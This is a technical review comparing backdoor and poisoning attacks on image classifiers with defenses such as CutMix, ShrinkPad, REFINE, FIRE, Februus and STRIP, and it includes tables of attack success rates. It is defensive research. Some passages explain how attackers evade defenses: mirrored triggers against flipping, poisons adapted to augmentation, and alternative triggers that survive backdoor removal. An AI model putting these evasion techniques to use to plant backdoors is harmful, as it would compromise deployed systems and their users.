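Some kinds of augmentation hinder the attacker. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested two methods that combine training images. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image over another and divides the label by area, so an image that is one quarter truck and three quarters deer is labeled 25 percent "truck".

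The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a 4×4 patch added to training images of one target class. One version of the attack patched every training image in that class, and the other patched 10 percent of them. The figures are the percentage of patched test images from another class that the network assigned to the target class, averaged over four runs.

| Training method | ASR, all patched | Clean accuracy, all patched | ASR, 10% patched | Clean accuracy, 10% patched |
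|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 85 | 57 | 94 |
| Mixup | 100 | 85 | 42 | 95 |
| CutMix | 36 | 94 | 23 | 95 |

CutMix weakened the backdoor considerably in both versions. It also raised clean accuracy by 9 points when the whole class had the patch. A network trained on such a class can identify it by the patch alone, and then fails on images of the class without the patch. Turner and colleagues saw the same failure when they poisoned all the images of a class. One class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so misclassifying nearly all of its clean images would account for the low baseline accuracy of 85 percent.

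Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix works because it can cut the patch apart, while mixup leaves the patch associated with its class. The labels probably matter too. If mixup blends a patched truck at 30 percent strength with a deer, the patch appears at 30 percent strength and the label is 30 percent "truck", so the two still match. With CutMix, a small rectangle can contain the whole patch at full strength but count for only a few percent of the label, so the patch is no longer a reliable sign of the class.

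These results are compatible with the idea that flips and crops can help a trigger survive. Both move the trigger and keep the full label, so each intact copy trains the network to recognise it at a new position. In Borgnia and colleagues' formula for CutMix, the pasted rectangle keeps its coordinates, so a patch from the bottom-right corner stays there. CutMix damages the trigger or weakens its link to the label without training the network to recognise it in new positions.

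Their experiments do not cover flipping or padding at test time, so they do not show whether CutMix and Flip would work well together. Also, only someone who trains the model can use CutMix.

An attacker can also prepare for strong augmentation, at least in a related kind of attack. Borgnia and colleagues also tested Witches' Brew, which uses no trigger but makes small changes to training images so that the trained model misclassifies one particular test image. With random flips and crops in training, it succeeded 90 percent of the time. A version of mixup that blends four images cut this to 5 percent, but the rate rose to 55 percent when the attacker used the same augmentation to prepare the poisoned images. Adapting the attack to CutMix didn't help. The ordinary attack succeeded 75 percent of the time and the adapted one 60 percent, perhaps because the attacker can't know in advance where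 the cuts will fall.

### Photographs of printed images

When an attacker puts a trigger on a real object, its position and size in a photograph depend on the camera's distance and angle, even if no defense alters the image. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) reports that such conditions severely weaken backdoors, and proposes an attack called "physical transformations for backdoors" to make backdoors more robust.

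Li and colleagues expected the enhanced attack to work on photographs because flips, shifts and resizing resemble some of the changes a camera introduces. They printed a few CIFAR-10 test images containing the BadNets trigger and photographed them from near and far. The BadNets+ model classified all the photographs shown in the paper as "deer", while the standard BadNets model labelled each one correctly. They got the same result with photographs of triggered pictures quite unlike the CIFAR-10 training images. They suggest that the network had linked the trigger to the target class so strongly that it partly ignored the rest of the picture.

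The direction of the result is clear, but the test was small. Li and colleagues give no success rate over a larger set of photographs. For the printed CIFAR-10 images, they describe only changes in distance. Viewing a print from the side would distort the trigger in ways that flipping, shrinking and padding do not imitate, so a model trained only on those three changes might not recognise the trigger.

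## What does padding cost in accuracy, and how does it compare with newer input-level defenses?

In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested ShrinkPad at different padding sizes on a CIFAR-10 classifier attacked with BadNets. As the padding grew and the images shrank, both the ASR and the clean accuracy fell. The same happened with BDMAE, a defense that hides parts of an image and fills them in again, when they hid a larger share of each image.

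Their explanation is that the defense has no information about which pixels belong to the trigger, so it has to change all of them, including those that show the object. At the padding size in their main tests, ShrinkPad lowered clean accuracy from 91.2 to 84.5 percent, and the attack still succeeded 13.4 percent of the time.

They support this with a bound on how far a transformation can change a model's predictions:

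E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖₂ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

Here F(x) is the model's list of K class probabilities for the image x, and x̃ is the transformed image. The distributions μ and μ̃ describe the network's internal features before and after the transformation. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance needed to move the first distribution onto the second. The factor α increases as x̃ depends more closely on x. If a transformation hardly moves the features, the predictions can hardly change, so a triggered image keeps the attacker's label.

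The bound does not prove that every transformation faces the trade-off. A prediction can stay the same even when the features move a long way. A transformation that moved only the features of triggered images could stop the attack without lowering accuracy on clean ones, but ShrinkPad cannot do this because it treats all images alike. The bound also gives no information about a transformation without randomness, such as a flip, if pixel values are continuous, because α is then infinite. The bound is more useful as an intuition than as a limit on what a defense can achieve.

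### ShrinkPad's scores in later tests

In *C² ATTACK*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested ShrinkPad on classifiers built from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Chen, Shao and colleagues used ResNet-18, as did Miah and Bi. The table lists their CIFAR-10 results in that order, with clean accuracy followed by ASR, in percent.

| Attack | CLIP, 2025 | ResNet-18, 2025 | ResNet-18, 2026 |
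|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, no defense | 96.9 / 100 | 91.2 / 100 | 95.0 / 100 |
| BadNets, ShrinkPad | 93.1 / 1.6 | 84.5 / 13.4 | 69.9 / 49.5 |
| Blended, ShrinkPad | 93.6 / 1.8 | 84.0 / 5.9 | 73.1 / 29.9 |
| WaNet, ShrinkPad | 92.3 / 86.5 | 84.5 / 34.8 | 55.6 / 59.2 |

The CLIP result for BadNets agrees with the 1.5 to 1.6 percent that Li and colleagues measured with ShrinkPad-4. The 49.5 percent in the last column is about thirty times as high, and clean accuracy fell by 25 points.

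Trigger size explains part of the gap. Miah and Bi used a 6×6 patch, while Li and colleagues used a 3×3 one. Under ShrinkPad-4, a 6×6 corner patch always overlaps its original position. The overlap averages 44 percent of the patch's original area across the 25 placements, ignoring the shrinkage, compared with 16 percent for a 3×3 patch. But Chen, Shao and colleagues also used a 3×3 patch, and their ASR was 13.4 percent.

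Neither ResNet-18 study reports its padding size, but a difference in size alone cannot explain why Miah and Bi found both a higher ASR and a greater loss of clean accuracy. Shrinking the image less should raise the ASR but preserve more clean accuracy, and shrinking it more should do the reverse. The network is not an obvious cause either, since ShrinkPad worked well on designs as different as VGG-19, ResNet-34 and CLIP.

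Random cropping in training does not fully explain the gap either. Cropping after stamping can teach a network several trigger positions, which could explain the surviving trigger but not the lost accuracy. Training without crops would explain the lost accuracy, and would also fit the surviving trigger if the patch was large. Neither study reports enough about its training to confirm this, so the cause of the gap is unknown.

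There is better evidence that training affects how much padding reduces accuracy. Chen, Shao and colleagues included PhysicalBA, their name for the enhanced attack, which trains on transformed images. ShrinkPad lowered that model's clean accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 6.3 to 7.1 points for the other six.

Miah and Bi's ShrinkPad results on other datasets also suggest something unusual in their set-up. On GTSRB, the road-sign dataset, average clean accuracy fell from 93.3 to 8.2 percent. Padding alone does not make road signs unreadable, since a different network in the *Kill it with FIRE* tests correctly labelled 91.7 percent of padded road signs that carried one kind of trigger.

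When padding lowers clean accuracy this much, the ASR is hard to interpret. In one test on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, clean accuracy was 7 percent and the ASR was 100 percent. The network was probably putting nearly every padded image in the target class, with or without a trigger. This cannot explain all of the 49.5 percent ASR on CIFAR-10. Even if the network had put every misclassified clean image in the target class, those would make up only about 33 percent of the images from other classes.

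ShrinkPad did better in Chen, Shao and colleagues' test on larger images, which used 50 classes of ImageNet, images 224 pixels wide and a 20×20 trigger. It reduced the ASR of BadNets from 99.6 to 2.7 percent and lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. Triggers can therefore be sensitive to location in larger images too, but without the padding size, we can't tell how many pixels a trigger must move before it stops working.

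### Triggers that cover the whole image

A defense can move a patch trigger to a different location. Many newer triggers are spread over the whole image, and ShrinkPad's results against them depend on how shrinking and padding change the pattern.

WaNet's trigger is a slight, smooth warp of the whole image. Moving the image moves the warp with it, and ShrinkPad-4 would shrink the warp by only an eighth. This probably explains why WaNet's attack success rate was still at least 34.8 percent with ShrinkPad in all three studies.

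A trigger can depend on position even if it has no single location. SIG, for example, adds a faint sinusoidal wave of brightness. Miah and Bi measured an ASR of 0.1 percent for SIG after ShrinkPad, but 95.3 percent after a step that shrinks the image and then enlarges it to its original size. Enlarging the image restores the spacing and position of the stripes, whereas ShrinkPad leaves them narrower and displaced. With ShrinkPad-4, stripes that start in step with the originals are half a cycle out after four cycles, so light stripes fall where the original trigger has dark ones.

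After ShrinkPad, the network gave the attacker's label to only 0.1 percent of the images with stripes, but it labelled only 36.1 percent of those images correctly, compared with 74.2 percent of clean images. The displaced stripes still interfered with recognition.

Another attack, BATT, uses a rotation of the whole picture as its trigger. Shrinking and moving a picture leaves its angle unchanged, and the attack still succeeded 100 percent of the time in tests by Chen, Shao and colleagues. Flipping the picture would reverse the direction of the rotation, so it might work better, but they did not test it.

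Hu and colleagues' own attack uses a concept, such as an engine or a mirror, as the trigger. A separate program scores how strongly each training image shows the concept, and the attacker gives the highest-scoring images the target label without changing any pixels. After ShrinkPad, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 100 percent. The trigger is part of the image's content, so a transformation that leaves the picture recognisable is likely to leave the trigger recognisable too.

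ShrinkPad fails against some triggers in Hu and colleagues' results. None of the attacks they list uses several trigger locations or trains on padded triggers, so these failures have other causes.

### Damaging the image and then repairing it

Several newer defenses are designed to avoid the trade-off by destroying the trigger with a strong transformation and then repairing the rest of the image. They rely on generative networks, which have learned what ordinary images look like.

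ZIP applies a simple transformation, such as a blur, to break up the trigger. It then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps, to restore the lost detail. SampDetox adds noise to hide the trigger, then uses diffusion models to remove the noise. Both methods rely on the diffusion model to restore the object but not the trigger.

BDMAE uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and works in four steps:

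1. Hide parts of the image and let the autoencoder restore them.
2. Compare the original with the restorations, looking for places where the picture or the predicted label changes.
3. Refine the suspected area, using the expected shape of a trigger.
4. Blend the restored pixels into the original there, and classify the result.

BDMAE can leave most of the image unchanged, so it reduces accuracy less. The table shows Chen, Shao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy followed by ASR in each cell, both in percent. It includes their own defense, REFINE, explained later in this section.

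| Attack | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.5 / 13.4 | 89.5 / 3.2 | 82.0 / 19.1 | 90.4 / 0.8 |
| Blended | 84.0 / 5.9 | 89.1 / 84.8 | 81.5 / 3.7 | 89.9 / 1.7 |
| WaNet | 84.5 / 34.8 | 87.5 / 99.9 | 81.8 / 7.6 | 90.3 / 1.0 |
| BATT (rotation) | 86.1 / 100 | 91.7 / 100 | 82.3 / 98.9 | 90.5 / 1.2 |
| Label-consistent | 85.9 / 9.6 | 90.2 / 4.6 | 81.9 / 90.1 | 91.0 / 0.8 |
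| Adaptive-Patch | 84.4 / 9.3 | 89.1 / 10.3 | 81.7 / 78.5 | 90.3 / 0.8 |
| PhysicalBA (enhanced) | 90.1 / 13.7 | 93.1 / 3.8 | 78.3 / 25.2 | 90.8 / 1.7 |

BDMAE stopped most of the patch attacks with little loss of accuracy, but it was nearly useless against triggers that covered the whole image. ZIP worked well against Blended and WaNet but poorly against several patches. ShrinkPad was not clearly better against any one kind of trigger. It left a lower ASR than ZIP in four of the seven rows, though not against WaNet.

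PhysicalBA is the only attack in this comparison that trains on transformed triggers. BDMAE reduced its ASR to 3.8 percent, probably because it searches each image for the patch rather than relying on moving it. ShrinkPad reduced it to 13.7 percent, which is surprising because Li and colleagues' enhanced attacks had almost fully survived ShrinkPad-4. The defense may have shrunk the images more than the attack's training covered. The enhancement did help on the ImageNet images, where PhysicalBA kept an ASR of 56.7 percent under ShrinkPad, compared with 2.7 percent for ordinary BadNets.

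Chen, Shao and colleagues do not describe any of the seven attacks as multi-location. Their label-consistent attack uses the single BadNets square instead of triggers in four corners. Adaptive-Patch is named for a different goal, preventing poisoned and clean images from forming separate groups in the network's internal features.

### Lite-BD: shrinking, restoring and filtering

Miah and Bi chose their transformation by testing ten pairs of operations, each a distortion and its approximate reverse, on 100 CIFAR-10 images under five attacks. Halving the image's size and enlarging it again lowered the ASR most on average, so they built Lite-BD around that pair. Blurring followed by sharpening came second.

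Lite-BD shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible detail to small pictures. The suspect model then classifies the result. If the label has changed, Lite-BD treats this as a sign that it has disrupted a trigger and keeps the new label.

If the label has not changed, Lite-BD filters the image by frequency. A Fourier transform splits the image into waves of different frequencies, from low (broad shading) to high (fine texture). Lite-BD groups these into bands, removes one band at a time and classifies each filtered version. If removing a band changes the label, Lite-BD uses that version. If several versions change the label, it uses the one with the highest-frequency band removed, because fine texture matters least to recognition. If none do, it treats the image as clean and returns the original.

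The resizing and filtering stages work against different triggers. In a test on 1,000 images per attack, resizing alone cut the attack success rate of BadNets to 4.0 percent but left SIG at 95.3 percent. Filtering alone cut SIG to 3.2 percent but left BadNets at 98.2 percent.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent, except for time. "Triggered accuracy" is the share of triggered images that the network labels correctly. The first three columns are averages over ten attacks, and Lite-BD appears once for each of its two super-resolution networks.

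| Defense | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | ASR | ASR, BadNets | ASR, WaNet | ASR, SIG | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 69.6 | 36.0 | 39.0 | 49.5 | 59.2 | 0.1 | not given |
| ZIP | 87.9 | 51.2 | 40.4 | 100 | 5.4 | 92.0 | 1.70 |
| SampDetox | 77.9 | 49.8 | 29.4 | 98.8 | 5.4 | 30.7 | 6.17 |
| Lite-BD, Real-ESRGAN | 88.2 | 82.1 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 35.6 | 0.05 |
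| Lite-BD, SwinIR | 86.3 | 73.6 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.06 |

Lite-BD did best overall on CIFAR-10, but stronger shrinking lowered the triggered accuracy along with the ASR. It worked less well elsewhere. On road signs, the Real-ESRGAN version left BadNets with an ASR of 54.4 percent.

Some of the road-sign figures are also hard to reconcile. Against the attack LIRA, this version had a triggered accuracy of 80.4 percent and an ASR of 51.5 percent. These add up to 131.9 percent, although an image can count towards both only if its true class is the target. The CIFAR-10 results don't have a discrepancy this large.

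ZIP failed completely against BadNets here but left an ASR of only 19.1 percent in Chen, Shao and colleagues' test. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion models rebuilt their 6×6 patch along with the picture. But patch size cannot be the only factor, because ZIP also left an ASR of 90.1 percent against the label-consistent attack, which used a 3×3 square.

Miah and Bi describe none of their ten attacks as multi-location or as adapted to the defenses. Since Lite-BD leaves the trigger in place, training the backdoor on more trigger positions should not help an attacker much, but training it on blurred triggers might. In the closest available evidence, Salem and colleagues halved and then enlarged the images, and their dynamic triggers still succeeded 57 to 67 percent of the time. They used plain enlargement and no frequency filter, so Lite-BD could do better.

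### REFINE: changing the input and the meaning of the output

Other input-level defenses need the model to give the same answer for the original input and the transformed one. REFINE drops this requirement by changing what each of the model's answers means.

The defender first chooses a random one-to-one mapping between classes in which no class maps to itself. In one example, the user reads the model's answer "airplane" as "cat", and "deer" as "frog". The defender then trains a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, to change inputs before they reach the suspect model, whose weights stay fixed. The U-Net must turn a picture of a cat into an image that the model classifies as an airplane.

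Training needs clean images but no labels, because REFINE uses the suspect model's own predictions on the original images. It minimises

L = L_ce + λ · L_sup

The first term, a standard classification error, is small when the remapped answers match those predictions. The second term makes the transformed images of one class resemble each other and differ from those of other classes. The U-Net no longer has to preserve the original image, and a person cannot recognise anything in its output.

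REFINE kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 3 percent against all seven attacks on both datasets, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than 3 points. Without the remapping, REFINE preserved accuracy, but the ASR was 63 to 99.5 percent for every attack except PhysicalBA. Chen, Shao and colleagues take this to confirm that a fixed output causes the trade-off.

The difference may also come from REFINE's label mapping. If a trigger got through the U-Net and the model predicted "deer", the mapping would change the prediction to "frog", and the attack would count as a failure even though the backdoor had activated. A low ASR is therefore weaker evidence for REFINE than for other defenses. Chen, Shao and colleagues do not report how many triggered images received the right label. For BadNets, they show that the features of triggered and clean images from one class mix together after the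 transformation, which suggests that the U-Net had removed the trigger.

Chen, Shao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how REFINE works and fine-tunes the backdoored model together with a simulated U-Net and a random mapping. REFINE still reduced the ASR to about 1 percent on both datasets, probably because the defender's mapping and U-Net differ from the attacker's. The fine-tuning also lowered the backdoored model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7 to 84.5 percent, which might warn a user. The result covers only one adaptive strategy, and the researchers acknowledge that REFINE has no theoretical guarantee.

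REFINE requires much more from the user than ShrinkPad. Training the U-Net took about 37 minutes on CIFAR-10, after which classifying 10,000 images took 6.3 seconds. With only a tenth of the training images, clean accuracy fell to 78 percent. Standard REFINE also needs access to the model's weights to calculate gradients. A user with only API access can train a substitute model on the suspect model's confidence scores and fit the U-Net to the substitute. This version kept the ASR below 4 percent, with a clean accuracy of 87 to 90 percent.

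### FIRE: correcting the signal inside the network

FIRE changes the network's internal features as it processes an image, rather than changing the image itself. Like padding, it works at test time and leaves the weights unchanged. It is based on the assumption that, in at least one layer, a trigger shifts those features by roughly the same amount and in the same direction in every image. If so, subtracting the shift should restore the correct prediction.

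The defender estimates the shift from averages:

b = λ(m_trig − m_clean) + (1 − λ)(m_trig − m_aug)

Here m_trig is the average feature vector of the triggered images seen so far, m_clean is the average for a small set of clean images, and m_aug is the average for blurred and recoloured copies of the triggered images. FIRE uses the last term because such changes tend to damage a trigger more than they damage the object. FIRE subtracts b in an early layer and, if the prediction does not change, tries the next layer.

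*Kill it with FIRE* compares FIRE with ShrinkPad by triggered accuracy in 21 cases, covering seven attacks on each of three combinations of network and dataset. FIRE's estimate of the shift improves with each triggered image, so its results depend on an image's position in the sequence. These are the results for three of the attacks on a PreActResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ShrinkPad | FIRE, first triggered image | FIRE, tenth triggered image |
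|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 67.4% | 22.6% | 86.2% |
| Blended | 33.8% | 25.4% | 64.0% |
| WaNet | 65.6% | 17.6% | 71.4% |

ShrinkPad did better than FIRE on the first triggered image in 17 of 21 cases, but by the tenth image FIRE did better in 19. ShrinkPad would therefore often be the stronger defense against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The two methods also work together. When the experimenters used ShrinkPad to make the altered copies, FIRE matched ShrinkPad on the first image and then improved for six of the seven attacks.

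In this study, ShrinkPad had higher triggered accuracy than ZIP in 17 of the 21 cases, whereas Miah and Bi found that ZIP had the higher average. ShrinkPad took 3 to 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds for ZIP and 12 to 26 milliseconds for FIRE, which also needed 205 to 241 milliseconds once at the start.

FIRE needs a separate detector to pick out the images that contain triggers, and the timings leave out the detector's running time. ShrinkPad needs no detector but processes every image. If the detector flagged one image in a hundred, ShrinkPad would take 300 to 500 milliseconds to process the hundred images, while FIRE would take 12 to 26 milliseconds plus the detector's running time.

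None of the seven attacks places triggers at several locations or is adapted to FIRE, though one makes a different pattern for each image. An enhanced attack could weaken the estimate based on altered copies, since its trigger would survive the alterations. *Kill it with FIRE* acknowledges this and offers a version that doesn't use altered copies. That version performs poorly on the first triggered image, because one example is not enough to separate the trigger's effect from the image's content.

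### Why the backdoor is still in the model

Since none of these defenses removes the backdoor, an attacker can look for inputs that still activate it after the transformation.

An attacker who knows that the user applies Flip, which mirrors every image, can stamp a mirrored copy of the trigger square in the bottom-left corner. The flip then puts the original square in the bottom-right corner, where the model learned it. This should work on an ordinary BadNets model, without extra trigger locations or special training. The attack is much harder against ShrinkPad. In 24 of ShrinkPad-4's 25 placements, black padding covers at least part of the bottom-right corner, so the attacker cannot restore the whole trigger there.

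Patterns other than the original trigger may also activate the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) call these alternative triggers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They argue that training with poisoned images creates a region in the network's feature space that leads to the target class, and that many different pixel patterns can move an image into it.

To find such patterns, they first measure the average direction d in which the original trigger shifts the features. Starting from a clean image, they then adjust its pixels in small steps to maximise

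J(x) = −CE(f(x), y_target) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

The first term rewards a confident prediction of the target class. In the second, φ(x) is the image's feature vector, and its product with d is large when the features have moved in the trigger's direction. No pixel value may change by more than 32 levels out of 255.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor, this succeeded for 99.8 percent of images. Abad and colleagues then repaired the backdoored models with Neural Attention Distillation, the method that removed most of RobNet's backdoors. The repair reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 7 and 10 percent, but new alternative triggers still succeeded 63 to 85 percent of the time. After repair with BAN, a newer method, the alternative triggers succeeded 74 to 87 percent of the time.

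These success rates do not prove that the new patterns use the backdoor, because a standard adversarial attack allowed to change pixels that much can often force a chosen label on a network that has no backdoor. One such attack, which did not use the direction d, reached 99.9 percent on the same BadNets model. A separate experiment gives better evidence that d captures the backdoor's effect. When Abad and colleagues moved the features of clean images along d, without changing any pixels, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7 percent to nearly 100 percent.

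Abad and colleagues also argue that defenses which filter inputs are inherently ineffective against alternative triggers, because these can look quite different from the original trigger. They did not test any such defense, and their argument is stronger for filters that detect a known patch than for flipping or padding, which require no knowledge of the trigger's appearance. Alternative triggers are fine perturbations, each calculated for one image, much like the adversarial examples that Xie and colleagues largely stopped by random resizing and padding. ShrinkPad might therefore disrupt many of them, unless the attacker accounted for the padding when calculating them.

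## Do defenses that look for the trigger or test prediction stability cope with several locations?

Some input-level defenses search the image for a suspicious region and cover or repaint it. Others change the image many times and check how the predictions respond, which can reveal a trigger without locating it. How well these methods cope with several locations depends partly on whether each image contains several copies of the trigger or only one, in a location that varies between images.

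### Repainting the suspicious region

*Februus* finds the region with GradCAM, a method for showing which parts of an image contributed most to a prediction. Suppose the suspect model assigns an image to class c with a score of y_c. GradCAM takes the feature maps a_i of the last convolutional layer and gives each map one weight, its average effect on the score. It then adds up the weighted maps to get a heatmap:

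α_i = average over k, l of ∂y_c / ∂a_i[k, l]

heat[k, l] = max(0, Σ over i of α_i · a_i[k, l])

Februus replaces the hottest region with a plain box, which a generative network then fills in. The network was trained to fill gaps of random size and position in clean images. The suspect model then classifies the repaired image. The defender decides in advance how much to cut out, choosing the largest region whose removal lowers accuracy on held-out images by less than 2 percent.

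On CIFAR-10, with an 8×8 flower as the trigger, this reduced the ASR from 100 to 0.25 percent and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. Unlike a flip, it requires the model's weights, because GradCAM computes gradients.

Februus assumes that the trigger occupies a limited area and influences the prediction more than anything else in the image. A single copy satisfies this even if its position varies, since Februus computes a new GradCAM heatmap for every image. If one image contains two copies that excite the same feature maps equally, Februus should remove both, because GradCAM gives each map the same weight everywhere and the copies are therefore equally hot. Copies in different corners can be harder to remove, because border effects may make them excite different maps and so differ in heat. If the defender removed everything hotter than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, a second copy with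 a heat of 0.6 would stay in the image and could still activate a backdoor that responds to single copies.

The user could run Februus again on the repaired image, where the remaining copy should now be the hottest region. Each extra pass would also repaint more of every clean image.

The closest published test used a face-recognition model with 170 identities and a trigger made of several pieces, so that Februus would have to repaint several regions at once. Februus lowered the ASR from 100 to 0.32 percent, and the model labelled 91.4 percent of the repaired images correctly. *Februus* does not report whether one piece alone could activate the backdoor. If it could, Februus must have removed every piece, which would be good evidence that it can handle several copies. But removing any one piece would have been enough if the network needed them all.

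The evidence on moved triggers is weaker because *Februus* shows only example images, without a success rate. Salem and colleagues' dynamic triggers mostly survived the Februus defense.

Februus must also repaint a larger area when there are more copies. On road signs, accuracy began to fall when the trigger covered more than 14 percent of the image, and it dropped to 80.6 percent when the trigger covered a quarter. Four 3×3 squares cover 3.5 percent of a CIFAR-10 image, so small copies should stay well below 14 percent unless Februus cuts large boxes around them.

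### Covering blocks with the dominant colour

NEO needs only the model's predicted labels. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes NEO as covering random areas of a suspicious image with the image's dominant colour. The reasoning is presumably that covering a small trigger changes the label, while covering a similar area of background usually does not.

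Blocking works only if one block can hide the whole trigger. Suppose an image has a copy of the square in each of two opposite corners, and either copy activates the backdoor. Covering one leaves the other visible, so the label stays the same and blocking doesn't reveal the trigger. A 5×5 block has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, and none covers both corners. Testing every pair of positions would require about 307,000 predictions.

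Liu and colleagues similarly say that NEO is invalid for distributed triggers because it assumes the trigger is localized. A single copy that changes position between images still fits this assumption, because the blocker can search for it anywhere. Several copies in one image are therefore a more direct threat to NEO than to Februus, which can mark more than one hot region.

### STRIP: overlaying other images

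Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, test whether a prediction survives when other pictures cover the image. For each incoming image x, STRIP works as follows:

1. Blend x with N randomly chosen clean images, one at a time.
2. Get the model's class probabilities for each blend.
3. Calculate how uncertain each prediction is.
4. Average the results and flag x if the average is at or below a threshold.

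The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. If y_i is the probability of class i for the n-th blend, then

H_n = −Σ over i of y_i · log₂ y_i

H = (1/N) × Σ over n of H_n

An entropy of 0 means that the model assigns all the probability to one class, and higher values mean that it spreads the probability over several classes. The model in this example has three classes, cat, deer and ship, and a backdoor that makes it predict "deer". The table shows invented probabilities for the classes, in that order, for a picture of a ship with three overlays.

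| Overlay | Clean ship | Entropy | Ship with trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 1.17 | | 0.05 |

The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone. In one CIFAR-10 test, the entropies of clean images had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If they are normally distributed, 1 percent of clean images fall below 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27, close to the 0.28 that Gao and colleagues used. With that threshold, STRIP would accept the clean ship in the example and flag the one with the trigger.

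Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend. If the model labelled the three blends of a clean image "cat", "deer" and "ship" with complete certainty, H would be 0 and STRIP would flag the image, even though all three labels differ. The method works because blending two pictures usually makes the model unsure.

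With 100 overlays per image and a threshold that rejected 1 percent of clean images, STRIP detected all 2,000 triggered images for each of two CIFAR-10 triggers. It missed 1.85 percent of triggered images when the trigger was a small square on handwritten digits.

STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image and staying effective under an overlay. Both conditions still hold when the trigger appears at several locations. The overlay does not move the trigger, and an extra copy might even keep the prediction stable if the overlay hides the first one. Gao and colleagues did not test copies of one trigger, but they planted ten different triggers in one model. STRIP caught every triggered image when all ten led to the same class, and missed at most 0.1 percent when each led to its own class. Each test image contained only one of the triggers.

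A trigger that works only on certain classes does violate the assumption. Gao and colleagues trained a model with one that succeeded 98.2 percent of the time on seven chosen classes but under 20 percent on ships and trucks. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such a trigger unless the defender already has triggered images to examine.

### SCALE-UP: amplifying the pixels

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply all of an image's pixel values by several numbers, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cap the results at the maximum brightness. The statistic is the share of these brighter versions that keep the original label:

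SPC(x) = (number of n in S for which C(n · x) = C(x)) / |S|

Here C is the classifier and S is the set of multipliers. If a clean image of a ship keeps its label only at 3, its score is 1/5 = 0.2. If a ship image with the trigger is still classified as "deer" at every multiplier except 11, its score is 0.8. SCALE-UP flags images whose score is above a threshold. Images in some classes keep their labels more often than others even without a trigger, so a second version uses a few clean images per class to adjust the scores.

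The idea came from Li and colleagues' finding that making a trigger brighter did not weaken the attack. It can work when the trigger is a black-and-white square. On a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying the pixel values leaves black at 0 and white at the maximum of 1, so the square does not change while the picture around it washes out. A pattern of two grays with values 0.4 and 0.5 would disappear, because multiplying by 3 brings both to the maximum.

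SCALE-UP therefore assumes that the trigger survives amplification, which depends on the trigger's brightness and on what the network has learned. Guo, Li and colleagues also argue theoretically, for a simplified model, that the prediction stays fixed as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of benign ones. Neither the assumption nor the argument requires the trigger to be in only one location. Multiplying the pixel values leaves every copy of the trigger in place, so stamping more copies should not help an attacker evade the test.

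### TeCo: comparing different corruptions

TeCo, proposed by Liu and colleagues, measures how unevenly an image's predicted label withstands different kinds of corruption. It applies 15 common kinds, such as noise, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does. TeCo flags the image if the standard deviation of these 15 numbers is above a threshold.

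With only four corruptions, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4 and 3, a standard deviation of 0.43, while a triggered image might give 6, 6, 1 and 2, a standard deviation of 2.28. The assumption is that a trigger resists some corruptions but breaks easily under others, while the model stops recognizing a clean image at about the same level for most corruptions. In Li and colleagues' earlier experiments, for example, heavy noise left their square trigger fully effective, but a small shift weakened it.

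Placing the trigger at several locations does not by itself violate this assumption, but extra copies could change the score if a corruption damages one part of the image more than another. Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on seven attacks, including BadNets, Blended and WaNet, but describe none of them as using several locations.

The three methods differ in what they require from the user. The table assumes the five multipliers above for SCALE-UP and ten overlays for STRIP, a number that was enough in Gao and colleagues' road-sign test.

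| Method | Output needed from the model | Clean images needed | Predictions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities | Yes | 11 |
| SCALE-UP | Label | Optional | 6 |
| TeCo | Label | No | Up to 76 |

All three defenses only flag an image. The user then has to reject it or find the right label another way, whereas Februus, Flip and ShrinkPad always return a prediction.

### Is a more robust trigger easier to notice?

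A trigger that keeps working when the image changes can evade Flip, but STRIP looks for stable predictions. An attacker who makes a trigger more robust might therefore make it easier to detect.

Results from Guo, Li and colleagues allow a rough test of this argument. They measured STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10, which is the probability that STRIP rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. STRIP scored 0.989 against ordinary BadNets and 0.971 against PhysicalBA, the enhanced attack.

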